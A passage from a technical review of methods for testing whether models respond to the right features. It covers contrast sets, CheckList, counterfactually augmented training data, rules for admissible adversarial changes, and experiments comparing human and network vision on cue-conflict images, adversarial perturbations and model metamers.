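Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Consistency is lower still, partly because it requires a model to get every item in a set right. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right about each item will get both items of a pair right 64% of the time, but all six items of a larger set only 26% of the time. Testers comparing consistency across tasks should therefore make the same number of edits to each original item.

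The UD English result shows what the consistency score adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Assuming that both scores cover the same 150 sentences, the model was right about only the original in 64.7 − 17.3 = 47.4% of pairs, and about only the edited version in 46.0 − 17.3 = 28.7%. Since such sentences usually offer just two sensible choices, the model must have given the same answer twice in most of these pairs. The first group is mainly over-invariance. In the second, the edit made a wrong answer correct, so a tester who looked only at the edited sentences would have credited the model.

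Lower scores on edited items could also mean that the edits made the items harder or less clear. To check this, members of the research team who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original and 100 edited items from each of four datasets. Their scores were lower on the edited items by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, far smaller drops than the models'. On Quoref their scores fell by 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's 15.1-point drop, so difficulty or faulty edits may explain a good part of the model's drop.

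The editors did not consult a model as they worked. If editors keep only the edits that one model gets wrong, that model will score zero whatever its ability, and other models' scores will depend on how closely they resemble it. Gardner and colleagues accept trying a model on a few early edits to decide which phenomena to focus on, but not during the actual editing. They also recommend labelling each edit by type. On DROP, the model's F1 score was 67.5 on questions edited to add reasoning steps and 47.3 on those edited to change the order of events. Extra steps make a question harder in the ordinary sense, so difficulty alone does not explain the model's errors.

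Making the edits takes a manageable amount of time. For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Edits for the parsing task took about 15 minutes each.

Contrast sets contain few surface edits, so they reveal little about over-sensitivity. Gardner and colleagues suggest leaving these easier edits to programs that paraphrase a text or replace words. They want experts to write the essential edits, because a program that could reliably change an item's correct class would usually need to be able to do the task already.

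### Tests that compare two answers

Programs can produce some essential edits when the form of the task guarantees their effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this in CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from software engineering. A tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling names or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a surface change and requires the same prediction. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect and requires the prediction to move in the expected direction.

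One pair of tests checks both kinds of change with nearly the same edit. The model judges whether two questions ask the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions doesn't change the correct answer, but replacing it in only one makes two matching questions differ.

| Edit | Required result | BERT, failures | RoBERTa, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name replaced in both questions | Prediction stays | 11.8% | 9.4% |
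| Name replaced in one question | "Not the same" | 35.1% | 30.1% |

Both models scored about 91% on the ordinary test. A tester who tried only the first edit would have missed the larger problem. It is also hard for a model to pass just by reacting to new names, because new names appear in both tests.

Invariance tests and many directional tests do not need labelled items, because they compare two predictions with each other. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which adapts CheckList's edits to large language models, points out that such tests do not check whether either prediction is correct. A model can therefore pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer both times.

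Some directional tests have the same weakness. In one, the tester adds a phrase such as "You are lame." to a message to an airline, and the model fails if its rating then becomes more favourable by over 0.1. Google's commercial model failed on 34.6% of messages in late 2019. But a model that gives every message the same rating would pass, because only a move in the wrong direction counts as a failure. A directional test can detect over-invariance only if it requires a particular new answer, as the test with one replaced name does.

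CheckList seems to help people find faults they would otherwise miss. In a study with language-technology practitioners, those who used it wrote about twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs. It is fast because templates and rules generate many cases at once, but a rule can give some cases the wrong expected answer, so a tester should still have people read a sample. For instance, changing a place name normally doesn't affect a message's sentiment, but it would in "The cabin was as warm as Antarctica."

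### What training on edited pairs reveals

Edited pairs can also serve as training data, and the results show testers how much depends on which features the editors change. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews. The workers had to make the new label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Over four weeks, the researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. They call the combined original and edited texts counterfactually augmented data.

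Such data can remove a misleading clue without anyone having to identify it. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 80 unfavourable reviews and 20 favourable ones. Editors reverse the verdict in each review but leave the genre unchanged, which adds 80 favourable and 20 unfavourable reviews containing the word. In the combined data, "horror" appears in 100 reviews with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label.

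The table compares the accuracy of BERT with that of a support vector machine, here a simple classifier that gives each word a weight.

| Training reviews | Word weights, original reviews | Word weights, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

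The edited versions raised accuracy on edited reviews far more than an equal number of new originals did, and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than two points. Part of the gain may come from learning how these workers edit. But the combined data also raised BERT's accuracy on reviews from another website, Yelp, from 85.3% to 89.4%, which learning the workers' editing habits would not explain.

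Later results were less favourable. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, cite one study in which such data did not help models judge sentence pairs from new sources. In another, it helped with question answering only if edited examples were much cheaper than new ones. A third study found that edited and new examples cost about the same.

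Joshi and He explain the mixed results by what editors leave unchanged. For example, an editor might reverse the label of a picture caption about two children eating a pizza by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children is the same in both versions, so it appears as irrelevant to the label as "horror" did in the film reviews. Yet changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the label. In a simplified mathematical model, Joshi and He prove that edited data can do more harm than good if editors change too few of the relevant features. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal, measured by the squared distance of the class averages from zero.

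They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs at a time, either ordinary pairs or pairs with a single type of edit, and tested it on several types.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

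Training on each type of edit improved performance on that type and hurt performance on the others shown here. On BoolQ, however, training on replaced words improved scores on every type of edit tested. When Joshi and He kept the amount of training data fixed but included more types of edit, accuracy rose on sentence pairs from another collection.

Larger edits may supply some of the missing variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely so that they expressed the opposite sentiment. In some settings, these rewrites were better training data for sentiment classification than hand-edited reviews. They are less suitable for a test, because when the model's answer changes after a large rewrite, it is hard to tell which feature the model responded to.

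A test could easily miss a relevant feature. Two workers edited each of the film reviews, and Kaushik and colleagues compared the places they had changed. Both workers had changed only about a quarter of the places that either had changed. The verdict of a review usually depends on many phrases, and a single edit tests the model's response to only some of them. A model could also pass a test on the kind of edits it had trained on and still ignore other relevant features, so a tester needs to vary the edits and keep them out of the training data.

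### Deciding which changes a test may use

A tester must also state which changes count as surface changes. A norm limit is the easiest rule to apply, because a program can check it and search the whole permitted range. But it excludes most surface changes people encounter, such as a new background, and a large limit also allows essential changes. No simple replacement is likely to fix this, because a perfect distance measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

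A list of transformations, such as small rotations, typing errors or replaced names, adds larger changes and is nearly as easy to automate. But a model can do well on the list and fail on anything outside it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) notes that a defence against small pixel changes does not protect a model against small rotations. The paper proposed a contest with a warm-up round of three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that changes position, and expected many entries to withstand those three without being robust in general.

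In the main contest, attackers could submit any picture, and the model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attack succeeded if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently chose the other. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules required them to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. A single confident error defeated a model, and the main prize was for the first model to remain undefeated for 90 days.

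Human agreement is the rule closest to the definition of a correct answer, and it detects a model that always answers "bicycle" as easily as one that can be misled by static. But having people judge the images is expensive, so the contest allowed each team only ten attacks a day. The rule also gives only one error rate, because there is no original picture to show which of the two failures occurred. To get separate rates, a tester has to apply the same rule to edited versions of known items.

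Which changes are worth testing depends on what could happen to the system in use. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as it keeps its content.
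- The attacker may supply any input that looks genuine to a person.
- The attacker may supply any input with a certain content, such as any picture of a cat.
- The attacker may supply anything.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers will put up with cropping or a film of a television screen, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change small. Cropping is a surface change for the question "Is this the protected match?", and a test limited to invisible changes would leave out the attack that people actually use. Gilmer and colleagues criticise much of the research on small perturbations for this reason, though they exempt work that studies such perturbations for purposes other than security.

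Testers can use human performance to set a numerical limit for visible changes, as Hu and colleagues proposed in 2022. Suppose people recognise the vehicles in 97% of sharp street photographs, do equally well as the blur increases to level 4, and drop to 90% at level 5. The tester can then require a model to be as accurate at every blur level up to 4 as it is on sharp photographs. The limit applies to only one question, since blur that leaves a car recognisable may make its number plate unreadable. Individual photographs may also become unclear at lower levels without noticeably changing the average, so photographs still need checking one by one.

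The strictest rule admits only changes that people cannot detect. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025), Kamberov uses a definition from philosophy, by which two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person cannot then tell that they are distinct. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers. A classifier is robust in this sense if it always gives both inputs in such a pair the same label.

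No classifier can meet this requirement for some tasks, even though it sounds like a minimum. Suppose people can tell two grey patches apart only if one is at least 3% brighter than the other. A classifier has to label each patch "dark" or "light". A row of patches, each 2% brighter than the last, doubles in brightness after about 35 steps. Nobody can tell neighbouring patches apart, but if the first is "dark" and the last is "light", the label must change between some pair of neighbours. Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined if a classifier exists that uses all the labels and never separates Doppelgängers. Such a classifier can exist only if the inputs form at least as many groups as there are labels, with no chain of undetectable steps from one group to another.

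This is a reason for testers to keep items away from blurred boundaries, where even a perfect rule would have to treat two apparently identical inputs differently. Indiscriminability cannot define a whole test, because it does not show which visible changes alter the answer. A change of background is easy to see, and a fifth leg may be too. People can also easily tell most known adversarial examples from the originals, as Kamberov points out, so a test limited to indistinguishable changes would exclude many that researchers already use.

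### A procedure

A tester can combine these methods by starting from a question and having people check every edit. For example, the question might be whether the cyclist in a photograph is wearing a helmet.

1. State the question and the standard for its answer. The judges need to know, for example, whether a helmet with its strap undone counts.
2. List what settles the answer, here the presence of a helmet and its position on the rider's head. Then list what often goes with that answer, such as a racing bike or sports clothes.
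3. Write a surface edit and an essential edit for each item without consulting a model. A surface edit might replace the sports clothes with a suit. An essential edit might move the helmet from the head to the handlebars, so that a model cannot succeed merely by detecting a helmet.
4. Have several people label every version independently, without seeing the original or knowing the intended answer.
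5. Drop the versions on which the judges disagree, or keep them in a separate group, and report how many there were. If a hood hides the rider's head, "cannot tell" is the correct answer only if the question allows it.
6. Run the model, record its answer to all three versions of each item, and report both error rates and the paired score.

The tester should make surface and essential edits about equally large and use the same tools for both. Otherwise a model could tell them apart by their size or by traces of editing. The originals should also include riders without helmets, so that "no" is not always the right answer after an essential edit.

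Suppose a test has 200 items and the model answers 180 of the originals correctly. Among these 180, its answer changes on 18 of the surface edits and stays the same on 45 of the essential edits. On another 9 essential edits, its answer changes to "cannot tell", although the judges agree on a definite answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 180 / 200 | 90% |
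| Over-sensitivity | 18 / 180 | 10% |
| Over-invariance | 45 / 180 | 25% |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 9 / 180 | 5% |
| Paired score | between 108 / 200 and 126 / 200 | 54% to 63% |

The error rates leave out the 20 originals that the model got wrong, because both definitions require a correct starting answer. Those 20 count as failures in the paired score. The score also depends on how many of the other 180 items the model got wrong after both edits, which can be found in the item-by-item record. If there were 12, the paired score would be (180 − 18 − 54 + 12) / 200 = 60%.

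The tester can also withhold the part of the input that should settle the answer, to check whether a model can score well without it. Kaushik and colleagues gave a model only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. It labelled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly, compared with 34.7% for always giving the most common label. On pairs whose first sentence had been rewritten by editors to change the label, its accuracy fell to 15.4%. A model that cannot see the edited part gives the same answer before and after an essential edit, so it can be right about at most one version.

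Several recent benchmarks have some of these parts, but each covers only one kind of change. Brittlebench consists of surface edits, while CounterCount and MATH-Perturb consist of essential ones. Adding surface edits to the last two would let researchers measure both failures on the same items.

### Why a high score is weak evidence

Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model fails near a pivot but cannot confirm that it succeeds there, because nobody can write every possible edit. Even a perfect score on 100 randomly chosen edits of one kind is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% on that kind, because a model with a 3% failure rate still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The score gives no bound on the failure rate for other kinds of edit. Small differences between models also mean little at this size, because a paired score of 65% on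 100 items has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Requiring all judges to agree makes the labels more reliable but changes what the test covers. If each judge independently chooses the intended label 95% of the time, two judges will both choose it for about 90% of items, but ten judges will all choose it for only about 60%. Requiring many judges to agree therefore discards many sound items because at least one judge made a mistake. It also removes unclear cases that a model may meet in use.

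Edited pictures are often unsuitable for testing a model. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to alter photographs for their five tasks, then had two people label each result without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept a picture only if both people chose the intended answer and found the quality acceptable.

| Property edited | Candidates | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
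| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Colour | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

At that rate, a tester needs about 275 candidates to obtain 100 usable pictures with an altered number of legs. Reasons for rejection included hidden or unclear legs, visible edges around the edited area, and failure to follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that image generators may favour familiar arrangements, as the models under test do, but the rejection counts do not separate this from poor image quality. The accepted pictures are those a generator could draw clearly, so they may be easier to read than altered pictures in general.

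Even accepted pictures can carry traces of the generator. If the ordinary pictures are camera photographs and the altered ones are generated, the artificial look may itself cause a drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore had Gemini redraw the ordinary photographs too, without changing the answer, and put both groups through the same checks.

This did not remove every difference between the groups. In the task about direction, the ordinary objects faced front, back, left or right, while all the altered ones faced up or down. The Qwen3-VL 32B model answered correctly for 93.3% of the ordinary objects and 45.9% of the altered ones, but the gap could come from trouble with "up" and "down" in general rather than from expectations about a particular object. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the task as a test of rare directions. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need some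 objects that normally face up or down and others that do so only after an edit.

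## How people respond to the same changes

People supply the correct answers in most of these tests, so a model that disagrees with them counts as wrong. Researchers can also give people the same task as the model, with the same pictures and list of answers. The results show which features people use, how often they make mistakes, and whether people and models make mistakes on the same pictures.

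### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Most are cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. One shows a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence and the repainted one as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

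Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. (The paper also gives the viewing time as 300 milliseconds, but only 200 fits its stated trial length.) They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, so a random click had a 1 in 16 chance of matching the shape and the same chance of matching the texture. The table leaves out answers that matched neither, so guessing would give about 50% in each column.

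| Observer | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

If people's answers are the standard, "elephant" is wrong. Like the misread 3 on the texture of the 7s, the error counts as over-sensitivity or over-invariance depending on which original picture a tester uses for comparison. However, participants were told there was no right or wrong answer, so the experiment measured their preference rather than their accuracy.

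The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training images. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes. The correct label was still among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. When the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, the same kind of network trained on the new pictures reached only 10.0%. ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time when trained on the repainted pictures, compared with 22% when trained on the originals. Training on the originals put little pressure on the network to learn shape because texture was enough, as the extra pixel was for the MNIST digits.

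### Doubts about the shape score

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shapes and choose the category of the texture. They still showed a substantial preference for shape, which suggests that shape is hard to ignore, but they may also have had trouble recognising the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of the same images. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

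Style transfer also covers the background with the texture, which may give texture an unfair advantage with networks. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by making the background white and then gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as the background returned. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A network's score therefore depends heavily on how the test images are made.

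The score is also a ratio, the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. A rise in the score may mean only that a model has become worse at using texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. They replaced the icons with written names, added a "not clear" button, and weakened one feature at a time instead of setting two against each other. Twenty people saw photographs from 16 categories for 200 milliseconds each. The researchers disrupted shape by cutting each picture into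 a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the squares, and weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the main edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three networks kept.

| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
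| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and have no built-in bias towards texture. The large losses in the second column fit the first claim. But with smoothing, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%, so the network still relied on texture far more than people did. The experiment also cannot show whether a network would follow shape or texture if the two conflicted. As Burgert and colleagues note, a model may follow a conspicuous feature in a conflict without relying on it in ordinary pictures.

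*3DB* (2021) created a conflict between shape and texture without style transfer, by putting seven animal-skin patterns on eight computer-modelled objects and rendering them from many angles. Among pictures that ResNet-18, a small network, had classified correctly with the normal surface, the new patterns reduced accuracy by 90% to 95%. Nobody tested people on these pictures, and the network's wrong answers were not necessarily the animal whose skin pattern was used. Still, such a large drop is hard to explain if texture matters little to the network.

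### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs that were blurred or had added noise. As in the cue-conflict study, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. Training set size made the largest difference, and some of the most accurate models had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures.

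Equal accuracy does not mean that people and models respond to the same features. Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so their results match on 68. If they actually match on 76, their error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

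(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a value of 0 would mean that their failures overlap no more than chance predicts.

More accurate models made more human-like errors on five of the 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), but not on the other 12, which included those with noise, changed contrast and rotation. For sketches, some models trained on very large collections agreed with people about as well as with other models, or better. Most models made very similar errors to one another even when their designs differed. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same shortcuts from similar training pictures.

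The study also compared five versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. Networks with more of this training chose shape over texture more often, which looks like a step towards human vision. But it also made them worse at handling random distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found no such step when they tested 12 adversarially trained networks on new pictures that each showed only a shape or only a texture. The training did not significantly change the networks' preference, and it did not improve their use of either feature. The higher shape score on the older images may therefore reflect a loss of texture recognition. However, the new test takes its shapes from categories such as clocks and its textures from others such as strawberries, so it shows whether a network can recognise each feature but not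 which one it would follow in a single object.

### Shape and texture in vision-language models

Vision-language models come closer to people on the cue-conflict images than older networks do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked these models to choose one of the 16 categories. The models' shape scores ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Most scores hardly changed when the models wrote a short description instead.

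Prompts that asked about shape or texture could move the models' shape scores in either direction, between 49% and 72%, without much effect on accuracy. Pushing the models towards texture was often easier than pushing them towards shape. A model's shape score therefore partly reflects how it responds to the wording of the prompt. The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, and the doubts about the images apply to this study as well.

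*BareBones* (2026) tested newer models on a task that required the exact name of a species, using either a full-colour picture or a silhouette.

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |

The study attributes the losses to dependence on texture, but a silhouette also lacks colour and every contour inside the outline, such as the edge of a wing folded against the body. In another part of the study, no model recognised any silhouette for 137 of the 200 bird species. Many of these species may have outlines that nobody could tell apart. If so, blacking out the birds removes the information needed to identify them and is not a surface change. Without results from people on the same silhouettes, the drop cannot show how far the models differ from human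 vision.

Training with language may be one reason for the shift towards shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), small image models guided by language during training relied much less on texture than models trained on the pictures alone when texture and shape conflicted. CLIP, which also learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment.

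### Pictures altered to mislead a network

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested the long-held belief that adversarial perturbations have no effect on people. They used perturbations designed to mislead ten networks at once, some of which had an extra first layer that blurred the edges of the picture, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. In the main comparison, each perturbation had an ℓ∞ size of 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is large enough to notice.

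Thirty-eight people took part. In each session they saw pictures from one pair of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages) for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons, so guessing would be right half the time. To check that the perturbation did more than degrade the picture, the researchers also added it upside down. The flipped version had almost the same visual statistics but changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks kept aside for testing.

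People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Most but not all participants showed it. With the perturbation the right way up, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate on pets, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables.

In another condition, the perturbations were slightly larger (40 instead of 32) and neither available answer was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and had to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, more than half of the answers matched the category that the perturbation favoured. This is better evidence than the extra mistakes, because damage to the picture alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The effect was significant among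 the quickest third of responses but not among the slowest.

Whether the participants were mistaken depends on whose judgement defines the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that the perturbation left the correct answer unchanged, because people with unlimited time would still see the original animal. They checked this only informally, mainly by inviting readers to look at the examples. That is a weakness with perturbations this large, because a limit of 32 was enough to turn some small CIFAR-10 pictures into another class.

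Later experiments suggest that these changes can influence people even when they are not rushed. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when the changes were very small. This shows that people are sensitive to the changes, but not that they would call either picture a cat. The researchers attribute the effect to statistical patterns in natural images that people and networks both use.

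Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported a much stronger effect in the same year. Small perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks often changed the category people reported, and could steer them towards a category the researchers had chosen in advance. Perturbations of similar size designed with ordinary networks barely changed people's answers. Adversarially trained networks must therefore respond to some of the features that people use.

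A limit that looks harmless when tested with an ordinary network may therefore still allow essential changes, as with the attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network.

### Guessing what a machine would answer

Some adversarial images look like static or abstract patterns, yet a network assigns them to a familiar category with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone showed people such images in 2019 and asked which label they thought a machine had chosen. Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that people picked the machine's label well above chance for most of the images, and that this held across several versions of the task and methods of making the images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks judge what a thing looks like much as people do, but cannot distinguish looking like something from being it.

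Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in 2020, after reanalysing the data and running five more experiments. They found that agreement between people and the networks was much weaker and more variable, and that it depended on the images and the alternatives offered. For some well-known methods of making such images, people did not agree with the networks at all.

The two groups were partly measuring different things. Suppose a classifier labels a yellow and black pattern "school bus", and people must choose between that label and "goldfish". A person who sees no bus may still choose "school bus" because of the colours. If the other option is "taxi", the colours no longer help. A high score with the first pair shows that the label has some visible basis, even if the image seems meaningless, but not that anyone sees a bus in it.

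### What a quick choice from a list can show

Asking people to choose between two answers can reveal an influence too weak for them to notice. Suppose a perturbation decides the answer on 10% of trials and people guess on the rest. They will choose the favoured answer 10% + 45% = 55% of the time. With enough trials, even this small difference from 50% will be statistically significant. Statistical significance alone is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a change affects people, and it does not make their error rate comparable with a network's.

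A fixed list also prevents people from giving answers such as "a cat with strange skin" or "an aeroplane". In the cue-conflict experiment, people could report only one of the two categories they may have recognised. A related problem arises when researchers reduce a network's 1,000 possible labels to 16. Kim and colleagues found that networks with restricted answers identified the texture in 30% of cue-conflict images and the shape in 20%. With all labels available, they identified the texture in only 21% and the shape in only 4%.

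Showing people a picture for 200 milliseconds and then covering it with noise makes the comparison fairer to the network. It limits how much people can move their eyes to inspect details, and how much signals in the brain can travel back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. Most image networks pass information in one direction only. The short exposure also keeps people from scoring almost 100%, which would hide small effects.

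But people's answers after a brief glance are a poor standard for correctness. When models exceeded human accuracy in the 2021 study, people had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and Geirhos and colleagues note that they might do better with more time. Counting an extra leg on a dog takes a closer look, and people who could look closely were rarely wrong. Tests with brief viewing are therefore better suited to finding which features people notice first than to deciding which changes are essential.

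The choice of pictures can also bias a comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a study that cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last step lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points on average, but the machines' recognition by only 14. The researchers took this as a sign that human vision uses features that machines lack. When other researchers used a machine to find the critical crops, its recognition fell by a fairly large amount and people's by only a little. In both cases, the observer used to find the crops seemed uniquely sensitive to them.

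Similar selection affects two of the experiments above. Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict images only from pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, and Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that one ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Both choices ensure that a network's failure comes from the alteration, but they also make the unaltered pictures unusually easy for networks.

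### Pictures that a network represents as the same

In the experiments so far, researchers make a change and check whether the answer changes too. They can also work in the opposite direction, by finding different inputs that a network represents as the same and asking people whether they agree. Such inputs are called metamers, and human vision has them too. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both affect the eye's colour receptors in the same way.

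A model can have metamers too. Suppose a network layer receives three pixels, a, b and c, and passes on only two numbers, a + b and c. The images (0.2, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) both become (0.8, 0.5), so no later layer can distinguish them. For a real network, researchers record the values that a photograph produces in one layer, then adjust the pixels of another image, such as noise, until it produces nearly the same values there. The result is a model metamer of the photograph for that layer.

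In 2023, Feather and colleagues made metamers from over a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories, which gives a chance accuracy of 6.25%. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the results. People could recognise many metamers made from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. The same happened with two models of hearing, where people had to identify which of 793 words was spoken.

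A deep layer that represents a dog and a patch of noise as the same has discarded information that people need. Noise has no correct category, so this is not quite over-invariance, and the same applies to Borji's noise-like pictures. Jacobsen and colleagues made metamers that are stronger evidence of over-invariance, because they looked like clear pictures of another class.

Feather and colleagues also tried several training methods, including the use of repainted pictures and of blurred ones. Adversarial training made the metamers easiest for people to recognise, but no method closed the gap. Engstrom and colleagues had found something similar when they matched the representations of two photographs. Both results support the view that adversarial training makes a network's representation more like human vision overall. They do not rule out the harm that Tramèr and colleagues measured, because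 a metamer that people recognise as a dog could still have the wrong number of legs.

Metamers may be unrecognisable for different reasons in different networks. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), researchers switched between several networks every few steps while adjusting the pixels, so that the final image had to match the photograph in all of them. Deep-layer metamers from single networks remained unrecognisable, but those from groups of networks could look natural. An image that has to match in several networks is unlikely to reflect a quirk of just one. A test like Feather and colleagues' is still needed to measure how reliably people can name what these images contain.

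### Training models on human judgements of similarity

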